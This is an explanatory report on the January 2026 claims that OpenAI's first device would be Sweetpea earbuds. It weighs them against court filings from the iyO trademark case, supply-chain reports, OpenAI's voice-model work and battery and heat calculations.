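# Reports that OpenAI's first device would be an AI earbud codenamed Sweetpea

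## OpenAI's device project before the earbud reports, May to December 2025

In January 2026 a pseudonymous leaker, Smart Pikachu, claimed that OpenAI was preparing AI earbuds codenamed Sweetpea, and the Taiwanese business newspaper Economic Daily published a similar report days later. Together, the two reports described the earbuds as OpenAI's first consumer device, due in September 2026, with 40 to 50 million units planned for the first year. As of December 2026 OpenAI has confirmed none of this and has no device on sale. It told a court in February 2026 that no device would ship before the end of February 2027, and press reports, including *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), describe the first product as a screen-free smart speaker.

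### The io purchase

The earbud claim concerned a project that was already more than two years old. Jony Ive, who helped design the iMac, iPhone and iPad, left Apple in 2019 and set up a design firm, LoveFrom. In 2023 he began working with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That December, according to Fortune (2023), work on the project was still limited to hiring people and creating concepts. Tang Tan, then Apple's vice president of iPhone and watch product design, was about to leave Apple to lead the project's hardware engineering.

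OpenAI made the collaboration public on 21 May 2025. Altman and Ive (2025) wrote in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that Ive had founded a company called io a year earlier with Tan, Scott Cannon and Evans Hankey, and that its team would now merge with OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *The techie who allegedly showed Sam Altman and Jony Ive a drawing*, that the price was nearly $6.5 billion. The merger closed on 9 July. Ive did not become an OpenAI employee; LoveFrom stayed independent and took on design work across OpenAI. Tan, as hardware chief, was best placed to know what the team was building.

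Altman and Ive praised the device at length but barely described it. In a nine-minute launch video, Altman said Ive had given him a prototype to take home and called it "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". The on-screen text included the line "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year", which Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) later quoted. This was a promise to show something in 2026, and companies often unveil a product months before they ship it. Viewers sometimes confused the two. The federal appeals court that later handled a lawsuit over the io name took the video as confirmation that io planned to release a product in 2026.

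In the first weeks, leaks disagreed about whether the device was a wearable. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Won't Be Wearable, Court Filings Reveal* (2025) relayed a description of a "third core device" that would sit in a pocket, or on a desk beside a laptop and a phone. The Wall Street Journal had reported that people would not wear it on the body. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo described a device that hangs from the neck, and PhoneArena pointed out that the two accounts were hard to reconcile.

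In November 2025 Altman and Ive discussed the device on stage with Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of Emerson Collective. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the exchange in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. Altman compared using a current phone to walking through Times Square, and using the new device to sitting in a cabin by a lake. He said that the first prototypes were ready, that the device would be released in less than two years, that it would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life", and that more devices would follow.

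Quiroz-Gutierrez still thought it was unclear whether the device would have a screen. The idea that it would not came from press reports about prototypes, as Axios noted. The talk of calm and context also left open what physical form the device would take. Altman's November description could fit a desk speaker or an earbud.

### The iyO lawsuit and Tang Tan's statement

The most specific information about the device in 2025 came from a dispute over the name with iyO, a startup that grew out of X, Google's research arm. Axios' *AI computer on your ears* (2024) described the company's product, the iyO One, as a wearable computer consisting of two large, custom-fit earbuds that answer spoken queries and can pass through or amplify sounds from the room. It costs $999.

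iyO's founder, Jason Rugolo, had pitched the idea in 2022 to LoveFrom and to an investment firm that Altman had started with his brothers. Both declined. In March 2025 he asked Altman for $10 million. Altman answered that he was "working on something competitive" and that it was called io.

iyO sued on 9 June 2025, nineteen days after the launch video. Its theory was reverse confusion, in which customers of a small, older brand come to think they are dealing with a larger newcomer. iyO alleged that it had spent seven years and more than $60 million on its product, as The Fashion Law's *OpenAI Quietly Pulls "io" Branding Amid Trademark Clash with Google Startup* (2025) recounted, and that OpenAI's publicity was damaging its efforts to raise money.

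OpenAI's defence against iyO's trademark claims explains why its executives began telling a court what their secret product was not. A trademark claim has to concern actual or imminent infringement, and it is stronger when the two companies sell related goods. OpenAI therefore had a reason to say that its product was far from release and not worn in the ear. On 12 June it called iyO's claims "purely hypothetical and thus insufficiently ripe", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO's Bid to Block Use of Io Products* (2025).

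Tan's sworn declaration followed on 16 June, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's first AI device with Jony Ive won't be a wearable*. He wrote that the prototype Altman had mentioned in the video was "at least a year away from being offered for sale". Its design was not final, he wrote, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO* quoted this alongside two other statements from the same set of filings, and their wording differs in important ways.

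Tan was describing only the prototype in the video, as it stood in June 2025. He ruled out "wearable" devices, which would include an earpiece that sits behind the ear, even if someone could argue that it was not "in-ear". He also called the design unfinished, so he did not guarantee what would finally go on sale.

io's own brief reached further in one respect: "the first product it intends to offer is not an in-ear device". This is about the first product, whichever prototype it grew from, but the brief left out the word "wearable". Hankey's statement was the narrowest of the three. She wrote that io had "no current plans to offer a custom-molded earpiece product", which would leave an ordinary earbud in a standard size untouched.

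Tan's declaration and the brief are hard to reconcile with an earbud as OpenAI's first product, unless the company changed its plans after June 2025. An earbud could still be its second or third product without contradicting any of the three statements. Altman told the same court that he and Ive had set out to develop "a family of devices", so they had more than one product in mind from the start. The timing alone did not rule out the Sweetpea claim, since a sale in September 2026 would have come fifteen months after Tan's declaration.

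9to5Mac updated *'Not a wearable', court documents detail OpenAI's plans* to add the word "first" in two places, because OpenAI's statements referred only to io's first planned product.

The filings also contain the best 2025 evidence that the team was interested in earphones. Marwan Rammah, an engineer at io, told the court that he had ordered a pair from iyO in March 2025, and that io had bought at least 30 different headphones around that time to understand "the current state of audio products". In an email to Tan, he suggested buying a database of ear scans from iyO's vendor as a starting point on ergonomics. 9to5Mac's conclusion that io "obviously plans on releasing an in-ear device" goes too far, because a team designing any voice product would want to know what good headphones do. But the ear scans are harder to explain if nobody at io was considering a device for the ear.

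Judge Trina Thompson granted iyO a temporary restraining order on 20 June, and OpenAI took down the video and the web page. The video stayed offline, but the page returned in July and referred to "io Products, Inc." instead of "io", which Gruber (2025) interpreted as a workaround.

OpenAI appealed, but on 3 December 2025 three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the order in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* They read it narrowly, as barring OpenAI from using the name to market or sell products sufficiently similar to iyO's "audio computer", but not unrelated goods. The judges treated the two companies' products as related because both firms talked of replacing traditional computers and of a more natural way to use AI. They also noted that io's correspondence called its product "competitive" with iyO's. They did not have to decide what shape OpenAI's device had,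 so the ruling is not evidence that it was an earbud.

OpenAI kept to its position after the Sweetpea reports appeared. In a March 2026 brief, it argued that its "first hardware product will not be an in-ear device", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The claim now concerned the first product OpenAI meant to sell and no longer depended on a prototype from the previous summer. It does not rule out later earbuds.

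### Luxshare, Goertek and how supply-chain reports work

The other source of information was the companies that might build the device. On 19 September 2025, The Information's *OpenAI Raids Apple for Hardware Talent, Manufacturing Partners* (2025) described a recruiting drive among Apple's design, manufacturing and supply-chain staff and an approach to Apple's suppliers in China. Its account of the recruiting drew on interviews with ten current and former Apple employees. According to the summary in MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI had hired more than two dozen people from Apple that year, with stock grants that could exceed $1 million.

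Luxshare, a Chinese company that assembles iPhones and AirPods, had "already secured a contract to assemble at least one of OpenAI's devices", according to The Information, which cited several people with direct knowledge. 9to5Mac reproduced the passage in *OpenAI and Jony Ive poach Apple designers, target key suppliers*. OpenAI had only "approached" Goertek, another AirPods assembler, about parts such as speaker modules.

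One product that OpenAI had discussed with suppliers resembled a smart speaker without a display. OpenAI had also considered glasses, a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin. heise online's *Glasses, smart speakers, and more* kept these separate from the product discussed with suppliers, while MacRumors blurred the distinction. Earbuds were not among the products listed. The target for the first device was late 2026 or early 2027. Both suppliers' work on AirPods would suit an earbud order, but Goertek also makes parts for Apple's HomePod speaker, so its involvement doesn't show which kind of device OpenAI was planning.

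A consumer brand typically designs a product and hires a contract manufacturer, such as Luxshare or Foxconn (the largest), to assemble it. The work starts from a bill of materials, which lists every part and its cost but excludes the costs of assembly, development and marketing. The brand or its manufacturer then asks parts makers for quotes, often approaching several for the same part many months before production. Supply-chain leaks usually begin at these parts makers, because each request gives another firm a drawing, a specification and a volume forecast that its engineers, sales staff and managers can discuss with analysts, bloggers and reporters.

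Most of these firms know only about the part they supply. A maker of speaker modules learns how big the module can be, how loud it must play and how many the customer might want each month, perhaps along with a codename. It may not learn whether the module will go into a table speaker, a recorder or an earbud. The volume is ambiguous too, since ten million modules could supply ten million devices with one speaker each or five million pairs of earbuds. The customer may also send out a forecast to get a good price before it has ordered anything. The final assembler knows far more because it puts the whole product together. But it may have a contract for only one of several devices, and the brand can still cancel that device or move another ahead of it after the factory has built samples.

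Some people also have a financial reason to spread such information. Luxshare's shares rose 10% on The Information's report, according to TechCentral.ie's *Luxshare in talks with OpenAI to develop consumer device* (2025). A supplier's shareholders gain when investors expect a large order, which is a reason for caution about unit figures from unnamed sources in the trade.

The report lost more accuracy as other outlets repeated it. Pandaily's *OpenAI Partners with Apple Supplier Luxshare to Build a Pocket-Size AI Device* noted that neither OpenAI nor Luxshare had commented, but described the assembly contract as a deal to "co-develop" the device. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Partners with Apple Supplier Luxshare for AI Hardware* relied on a Chinese outlet that cited The Information, and listed the possible forms as glasses, a pin or a recorder, omitting the speaker. TechNode, relying on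 another Chinese site, wrote that Goertek "will provide" speaker modules and gave a shipment target of 100 million units. Figures of that size had circulated since the launch; in June The Fashion Law had mentioned reports of an internal target in the hundreds of millions.

The Goertek order was still unconfirmed more than a year later. In November 2026, a technology blog's post on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机* (2026) ("OpenAI's first hardware is not a phone"), treated Luxshare as the device's main manufacturer. The blog could confirm only that Goertek had been in contact with OpenAI about supplying parts, and knew of no reliable public evidence that an order had followed.

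## A pen, glasses or a speaker: reports of early January 2026

### The order reported to have moved to Foxconn

Until the last days of 2025, reporters expected Luxshare to assemble OpenAI's device. Around New Year, Economic Daily reported that OpenAI had changed its mind and would probably give the whole order to Foxconn. Benzinga's *OpenAI Shifts AI Hardware Manufacturing To Foxconn* (2026), published on 2 January, attributed the newspaper's report to supply-chain sources, who said that OpenAI did not want the device made in China and that production would take place in the United States or Vietnam. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China’s Luxshare to Foxconn* added that the device was expected in 2026 or 2027. According to Notebookcheck, Economic Daily also said the device was still being designed.

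OpenAI had not yet placed the order, but some outlets repeating the story wrote as if it had. Benzinga wrote that OpenAI had moved production, while Asianet Newsable wrote only that OpenAI was considering Foxconn (*OpenAI’s First AI Device Is Coming*, 2026).

Jing and Hsiao reported the same move in *OpenAI's Gumdrop device aims to break free from Apple, Google grip*, written for the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES and also based on sources in the supply chain. This is some corroboration, but the two newspapers cover the same manufacturers and may have spoken to the same people.

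DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's reported shift to Foxconn signals a push into consumer AI hardware* attributes the change to OpenAI wanting some distance from Chinese suppliers, because governments look closely at devices that handle so much personal data. A wish to avoid production in China does not fully explain the change, since Luxshare also has factories in Vietnam. Luxshare responded that its core business was progressing as planned, but neither confirmed nor denied that it had lost the order.

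OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), issued that January, invited American suppliers to work on the company's consumer electronics and other hardware. OpenAI hoped to bring "significant portions" of its manufacturing, including final assembly, to the United States over ten years, which left open where its first device would be made. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) noted that the request gave no budget or spending schedule.

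OpenAI and Foxconn already had a public agreement on data-centre hardware. On 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies would design server racks together and that Foxconn would make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States. OpenAI would get early access to the systems and an option to buy them, but it did not commit to buying any. It did not mention a consumer device in the announcement. Economic Daily suggested that Foxconn could now win OpenAI's orders for both servers and devices. The existing relationship made a device order more plausible, but OpenAI never announced one.

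Later reports contradicted the January account. In November 2026, 财闻 relayed a report from the mainland newspaper National Business Daily that named Luxshare as the sole assembler of the first device and a supplier of core components (*OpenAI首款AI硬件或于年底启动出货 立讯精密等中国供应商参与*, "OpenAI's first AI hardware may start shipping at year-end, with Luxshare and other Chinese suppliers taking part"). The technology blog on 凤凰网 cited another report that FIH, a Foxconn subsidiary, would assemble a different product, an OpenAI phone.

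The blog also cited Luxshare's chief operating officer, who had told investors in August that a custom product for a foreign AI model company was advancing quickly and would contribute to results in 2027. He did not name OpenAI. If the November reports are right, either OpenAI never moved the first device's order away from Luxshare or it later returned the order to Luxshare.

### The pen

Before the Sweetpea leak, the Smart Pikachu account mentioned "a pen" and a "to-go" audio device from OpenAI on 30 December 2025, according to Geo News' *What is OpenAI secretly building?* (2026). Geo News took these to be a single gadget. Asianet Newsable instead reported three projects, including the pen. If that is correct, the portable audio device is the closest thing to earbuds in these early reports. By 12 January, Smart Pikachu was claiming five devices.

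The South Korean newspaper Chosun Daily also reported on the pen, citing industry sources. According to TrendForce's summary of that report, the pen combined handwriting, speech and access to ChatGPT. Notebookcheck described it as about the size of an iPod Shuffle, Apple's clip-on music player, with a camera and a microphone. The pen would turn handwritten notes into digital text and upload them to ChatGPT.

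*OpenAI's Secret Jony Ive Project Could Be an AI-Powered Pen* (Small, 2026) based a similar description on "a newly surfaced patent". In that version, a camera watched the user write while ChatGPT suggested corrections. Companies can patent ideas they never build, so a patent is weak evidence of a planned product. The article also put OpenAI's investment in the partnership at $1 billion, far below the widely reported price of io.

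Several outlets used the codename Gumdrop, but not always for the same thing. Notebookcheck and mashdigi's *OpenAI is reportedly going all-in on "audio-first" technology!* used it for the pen, while Jing and Hsiao used it for OpenAI's first device.

### The new audio model

The Information focused on software. On 1 January 2026 it reported that OpenAI had spent two months combining teams to improve its audio models. Kundan Kumar, a researcher hired from the chatbot company Character.AI, led the work. TMTPost's *OpenAI Steps Up Audio AI Development Ahead of First Hardware Device Launch* (2026) attributed the report of plans for a voice-based device to three people who knew about the project. OpenAI declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Audio AI Models Ahead of New Personal Devices*.

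According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI plans to launch new audio model in the first quarter* (2026), the first device was about a year away, and a family of products might follow, again including glasses and a smart speaker without a display. The Information published more detailed plans for both in February.

ChatGPT's spoken answers came from a different model than its written ones. Current and former employees considered the voice model slower and less accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*. OpenAI wanted to release a better voice model by the end of March.

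A phone's screen makes up for some of a voice model's faults. A user can read a long answer, see that a search is still running or type a name that the model misheard. Without a screen, a few seconds of silence can seem like a failure. mashdigi blamed slow responses for much of the failure of two earlier AI gadgets, Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit r1.

Some of the delay came from how voice systems worked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the first ChatGPT Voice used three models in a row. The first turned speech into text, the second wrote a reply and the third read it aloud. Each had to wait for the one before it, and information such as tone of voice could be lost.

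Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model but still took turns. A small program called a turn detector had to detect when the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explained in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that if the detector triggers too early, the system cuts the user off, and if it triggers too late, the answer feels slow. Because the detector relied on silence, a pause for thought or background noise could also cause errors.

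Advanced Voice Mode also had trouble with interruptions. It could not revise an answer it had already begun. DigitalToday, relaying another report by The Information from March, gave the example of a customer who starts returning a product and then asks to exchange it instead. Even a listener's "uh-huh" could make it stop talking.

OpenAI was developing a model called BiDi, short for bidirectional, that could listen while it spoke. The prototype tended to malfunction after several minutes, sometimes by speaking in an abnormal voice. BiDi missed the March target, but OpenAI did release another model, gpt-realtime-1.5, in February, according to OpenAI Developer Community's *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers* listed modest gains in OpenAI's own tests, including about 10% in transcribing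 letters and numbers and 5% in audio reasoning.

Another model, GPT-Realtime-2, followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) emphasised its better reasoning and its ability to keep a conversation going while using other software. OpenAI did not say it could listen and speak at the same time. In June, Android Authority reported that some ChatGPT users were testing a model labelled "GPT-Bidi-1" that could do both at once.

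OpenAI released GPT-Live, a pair of voice models called GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026, a little over three months after the reported deadline. GPT-Live closely matches the descriptions of BiDi. Both models are full-duplex, meaning they take in sound while producing it. Many times a second, GPT-Live decides whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking while that model works.

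The engineering behind it also reduced delays outside the model. Uberti and Malkani described a connection method that starts a conversation after one trip across the network, down from six. The system also prepares the text model before the user asks anything difficult.

OpenAI's tests suggest the new design worked. People strongly preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI also reported that GPT-Live-1 was better at following a user's voice over traffic or nearby conversations. But ChatGPT users mostly talk to a nearby phone or computer, and a speaker would have to follow a voice from across a noisy kitchen, which is harder.

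Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, has also worked on privacy for OpenAI's devices, according to 凤凰网. He told reporters at the launch that voice could become "kind of the primary interface to computing", as Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported. OpenAI told the same reporters it had no hardware news.

GPT-Live could not combine voice with live video at launch, so it would not have been enough on its own for a device with a camera. It also runs in data centres, so a device that uses it needs a constant internet connection. SiliconANGLE suggested that OpenAI might build a smaller audio model that runs on the device, partly to save money. The Information's report did not include this suggestion.

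Cost would matter most for the "always on" device that mashdigi described. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, so sixteen hours of continuous listening would cost $48 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a device that listens all day would probably still need to do some of the processing on its own chip.

### What each device could do without a phone

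The reported products differ most in what they can sense and how they connect. The table below compares typical designs, and includes earbuds because later reports described them.

| Form factor | What it can see | What it can hear and say | What it can do without a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Handwriting and whatever is in front of its camera | Nearby speech; it has little room for a loudspeaker | Capture notes for later; live conversation needs a connection |
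| Glasses | What the wearer is facing, if the frame has a camera | The wearer's voice, with quiet replies near the ears | Take pictures and record sound; most current models need a phone for AI features |
| Smart speaker | Part of one room, if it has a camera | Everyone in the room, along with the television; it answers aloud | Almost everything, over home Wi-Fi |
| Earbuds | Nothing, unless the maker adds a camera | The wearer's voice and surrounding sounds, with private replies | Very little; current earbuds usually reach an AI service through a phone |

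A speaker is the easiest of the three to make work without a phone. It can draw power from the wall and has space for good microphones, but a model that needs an outlet has to stay at home. Glasses and earbuds go wherever the wearer goes, which fits Altman's promise of a device with the context of a person's whole life, but their batteries are tiny. Geo News expected the pen's user to talk to ChatGPT through a connected phone, so the pen might have become an accessory to the phone, which Altman and Ive wanted to improve on.

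A small device can have a cellular connection, but the connection uses power and produces heat. Humane's $699 AI Pin had one, and buyers complained of overheating and a slow interface (Shibu, 2026, *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue*).

The early January reports could all be accurate if OpenAI was working on several products, as both The Information and Smart Pikachu claimed. But the reports did not agree on which would come first. Notebookcheck presented the pen as OpenAI's first consumer device. The Information expected a device built around voice but did not specify its form. Economic Daily's report, as TrendForce relayed it, was about a manufacturing order and did not identify the product.

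The reports also differed on the release date. Economic Daily's sources expected 2026 or 2027, The Information's estimate implied around the start of 2027, and Asianet Newsable gave 2028 as a possibility. The Information's estimate best fits what OpenAI told the court in February.

Entrepreneur magazine published Small's article about the pen on 2 January and Shibu's about the earbuds less than three weeks later, on 22 January. Between those dates, OpenAI would not tell Axios whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

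## The leak that named Sweetpea, 12 January 2026

On 12 January 2026, Smart Pikachu wrote on X that the "to-go" audio device from its 30 December post was meant to replace Apple's AirPods and was codenamed Sweetpea internally. The post included a diagram and several technical and commercial claims. Android Authority's *OpenAI could launch earbuds with an 'unseen before' design later this year* (2026) reported the claims the same day.

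Smart Pikachu stated some claims with more certainty than others. The account said it was "hearing" fresh detail, but called the product's purpose "now confirmed" without naming who had confirmed it. It described the processor as a "target", said the release would come "near September", and said a home device and a pen were "still considered". Some later articles dropped these qualifications. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the claims. A representative said it was impossible to verify the facts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Targeting AirPods?*, and Foxconn did not respond.

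### A metal pebble and two earpieces

Smart Pikachu wrote that the "main device" would be metal and shaped like an "eggstone". Cult of Mac's *OpenAI’s first device might take on AirPods* gives the dictionary definition of that word, a limestone made of tiny grains that resemble fish roe. A simpler explanation is that the leaker translated 鹅卵石, the Chinese word for a pebble, which literally means "goose-egg stone". The device would hold two pills, which the owner would take out and rest behind the ears.

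Gizmodo took the pebble to be a case for the earpieces, as with AirPods, while Wareable thought most of the hardware would sit behind the ear and smaller parts, perhaps a speaker or sensors, would detach from it. The diagram fits Gizmodo's version better, since The Asia Business Daily described it as showing two pill-shaped modules inside an egg-shaped metal capsule. But "main device" is an odd name for a charging case. It may mean the pebble would do some of the computing, which would make a large difference to the battery.

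Some of the pictures in circulation did not come from the leak. Cult of Mac labelled its illustration as AI-generated. A rendering from the French site Frandroid showed metallic earbuds and a case, both with a "Sweetpea" logo, but a company would be unlikely to print an internal codename on a product.

AirPods play sound in the ear or at its opening, while a unit behind the ear has to get the sound around the ear. Some headphones do this by bone conduction, vibrating the skull so that sound reaches the inner ear without passing through the eardrum. Neowin's *New leak spills some beans around OpenAI's first AI device* reported that Smart Pikachu ruled this out for Sweetpea in a reply to another X user. The remaining options are a small loudspeaker that points forward at the ear canal, or a thin tube that carries sound into it, as in some hearing aids.

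An open loudspeaker would leave the ear canal free, so the wearer would still hear traffic and conversation. It would also be more comfortable, which Wareable considered essential for an assistant that people wear all day. The drawbacks are weak bass and replies that other people may overhear. Active noise cancellation also becomes much harder, because it works best when a soft tip seals the ear. Gizmodo called noise cancellation a must-have in a crowded city and doubted that the earpieces would make an impact unless they did more than copy the AirPods' best features.

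### Muscle signals and ultrasound

The diagram labeled parts that ordinary earbuds lack. In *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods*, The Decoder interpreted the labels as marking a window for EMG signals, a ceramic window for skin contact, a mainboard with a lithium-ion battery, and a module that transmits and receives ultrasound.

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to measure the small voltage a muscle produces when it contracts. The muscles that close the jaw run up the side of the head close to the ear, so a sensor there might detect a deliberate clench. The wearer could then wake the assistant or dismiss a call without speaking. A more ambitious system would try to recognise silently mouthed words, but a sensor behind the ear is far from the lips and tongue. Hair, sweat and movement also disturb such small voltages, and the software would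 have to distinguish a command from chewing.

The purpose of the ceramic window is less clear, but it might let radio signals pass through a metal shell, which would otherwise block them. It probably would not serve as the electrode, because ordinary ceramic does not conduct electricity.

Ultrasound is sound too high for people to hear. A transmitter sends out a pulse and a receiver times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a hand 17 centimetres away returns an echo after about a thousandth of a second. A device could use a series of echoes to tell whether someone is wearing it or moving a hand beside it. Wareable suggested that the module could give Sweetpea some awareness of its surroundings. In *OpenAI’s Mysterious AI Device Is Reportedly Tiny, Audio-Only and Called ‘Dime’*, Mohammed expected gesture control or a form of voice recognition that did not rely on microphones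 alone.

Both guessed a part's purpose from its label. The Decoder and TechRadar's *Big OpenAI leak claims the ChatGPT maker is developing an earbud-style wearable* credited the drawing to Smart Pikachu without tracing it further. Even a genuine drawing might show an early concept, and engineers often test sensors they leave out of the finished product.

### The 2-nanometre chip

Smart Pikachu's most surprising technical claim was that the device was meant to use a "2nm smart phone style chip" as its main processor, with Samsung's Exynos line the favourite. SoundGuys' *The race for AI earbuds just got real* (2026) pointed out that most wireless earbuds use a small, low-power processor.

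"2-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chip manufacturing. Most features on such a chip are much larger than two nanometres (billionths of a metre). Manufacturers kept lowering the number with each generation after it stopped matching any physical dimension. A newer generation generally fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for the same work, but it is expensive, particularly in its first years.

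An earbud that only plays music and passes speech to a phone does not need such a chip. The obvious reason to include one would be to run an AI model on the device itself, which is called on-device inference. This can shorten delays, keep recordings private and let some functions work without a connection, but it also requires memory, power and a way to get rid of heat.

The memory has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A fairly small language model might have 3 billion of them. If engineers compress each one to four bits, or half a byte, the model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and it needs more space to keep track of the conversation. The processor must also read nearly all of the parameters each time the model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. At ten tokens a second, it reads about 15 gigabytes every second. Phones can do this, but a typical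 earbud chip has far too little memory.

Even then, a model of that size would be much weaker than the ones that run ChatGPT in data centres. It could handle simple requests and pass the rest on. Saleem described such a division in *OpenAI’s “Sweetpea” Earbuds To Be Sold Under The Consumer Name “Dime”*, with most of the AI processing in the cloud and some on the Exynos chip. Gizmodo inferred from the same chip that Sweetpea might work without a phone. But Sweetpea would also need Wi-Fi or a cellular modem to connect to the internet on its own, and the press quoted no claims about either.

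### Battery life and heat

Smart Pikachu gave no battery capacity, so a calculation has to start from assumptions. Suppose that an earbud's battery stores 0.2 watt-hours and that a phone-class chip draws 4 watts when it works hard. These are round numbers, roughly in line with current earbuds and phones, and not specifications of Sweetpea. Dividing the energy by the power gives the running time:

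0.2 watt-hours ÷ 4 watts = 0.05 hours, or 3 minutes.

Headphonesty's *OpenAI Earbuds* (2026) gives Apple's AirPods Pro 3 a battery life of nearly nine hours with noise cancellation on. A 0.2 watt-hour battery can supply an average of about 0.022 watts over nine hours. The phone chip would draw about 180 times as much at full load.

If the same chip were in the pebble, with a battery ten times as large (2 watt-hours), it would run for half an hour. But that battery would also have to recharge the earpieces.

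An assistant's main processor can sleep until someone asks a question, while a tiny circuit listens for a wake word. If the processor runs at 4 watts for five seconds to handle each question, it uses 20 joules. The earpiece's battery holds 720 joules and the pebble's holds 7,200.

| Where the chip sits | Assumed battery | Running time at 4 watts | Five-second requests per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
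| Earpiece | 0.2 watt-hours | 3 minutes | 36 |
| Pebble | 2 watt-hours | 30 minutes | 360 |

The counts exclude the energy needed to play sound, listen and maintain the wireless link, so the real counts would be lower. TechRadar and Wareable noted that a unit behind the ear could hold a larger battery than one inside it. But even with twice the battery capacity and a chip that drew only 1 watt, the earpiece would run for 24 minutes.

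Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. As a rule of thumb, still air carries away about 10 watts per square metre for each degree that a surface is warmer than its surroundings. An earpiece with 10 square centimetres of exposed surface, running 10 °C warmer than the air, would shed about 0.1 watts. The chip in the example produces forty times that, against the wearer's skin. A pebble with 70 square centimetres would shed about 0.7 watts in the open and less in a pocket, so it too could run the chip only in short bursts. Wearing the device behind the ear does help with heat, as Wareable said, but only slightly compared with the excess.

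If Sweetpea had a phone-class chip at all, the pebble was the sensible place for it, which would explain why Smart Pikachu called the pebble the main device. The pebble would also resemble the object people described in 2025, something to carry in a pocket or put on a desk beside a phone. The earpieces could then use an ordinary audio chip and send speech to the pebble by radio. TechRadar and Wareable imagined the processor behind the ear, which is the least practical arrangement.

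### How an earpiece could use Siri

Smart Pikachu also said a second, custom chip would let Sweetpea "replace iphone actions by commanding Siri". Headphonesty later treated the two chips as one, describing a custom 2-nanometre processor based on Exynos.

A Bluetooth headset can already start Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by signaling the phone when the wearer presses a button. The phone then passes sound from the headset's microphone to Siri and sends Siri's answer back to the headset. A third-party earpiece could use the same connection to send Siri computer-generated speech instead of the wearer's voice.

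If the wearer said, "Tell Maya I'm running late and move dinner to eight," OpenAI's model could identify two tasks. The earpiece would open a Siri session and speak the instruction to text Maya, then do the same for the calendar entry. It would listen to Siri's replies to check that each task had worked, and the wearer would deal only with ChatGPT.

This would cover calls, messages, timers, reminders, music, smart-home controls and any functions that app developers had made available to Siri. The earpiece could not see the screen or navigate arbitrary apps. If the iPhone is locked, its owner has to unlock it before Siri will carry out some requests. Each task would take as long as a spoken exchange, and a misheard name could send a message to the wrong person. Apple could also break the arrangement at any time by changing how Siri behaves.

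OpenAI's iPhone app could also read the user's calendar or location with permission. But Apple reserves the closest integration for its own products, and Headphonesty listed awkward pairing and limited access to notifications among the problems rival earbuds have had for years. These problems matter more for an assistant than for headphones, because an assistant needs to know what has just arrived on the phone. TechRadar observed that Apple had just brought in Google's Gemini to help power a new Siri, so OpenAI's earpiece would have depended on software from two of its competitors.

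None of this obviously requires a custom chip, since generating speech and opening a Siri session are mainly software tasks, though a custom chip might use less power or keep a wireless link more stable. The Siri claim also fits poorly with a device that works alone. An earpiece that sends commands to an iPhone needs one nearby, and the phone already has a fast processor and an internet connection. Android users couldn't use the Siri function.

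### Parts cost, factories and the September date

Smart Pikachu wrote that the bill of materials would be "closer to a phone BOM" because the device's functions were "said to be stronger". A modern phone processor, its memory and unusual sensors would all raise the cost. The account did not say what kind of phone it meant, and the parts of an expensive phone can cost several times as much as those of a cheap one.

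Headphonesty listed the AirPods Pro 3 and Samsung's Galaxy Buds 3 Pro at $249, and Google's Pixel Buds Pro 2 at $229. If Sweetpea's parts cost as much as a flagship phone's, OpenAI would have lost money on each pair at those prices, unless ChatGPT subscriptions made up the difference. Headphonesty nevertheless expected the earbuds to cost $200 to $300. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) gave the same range as the expected price of OpenAI's smart speaker, so Headphonesty may have mistaken the speaker's price for that of the earbuds.

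The post said Foxconn had been told to "prepare for total 5 devices by Q4 2028", with Sweetpea first because Jony Ive's team had given it priority. Smart Pikachu did not know what all five were. Tom's Guide's *AirPods killer?* reported this as five prototypes ahead of a launch in the fourth quarter of 2028, which would contradict the post's September 2026 date. The quote more naturally reads as a schedule for several products over almost three years.

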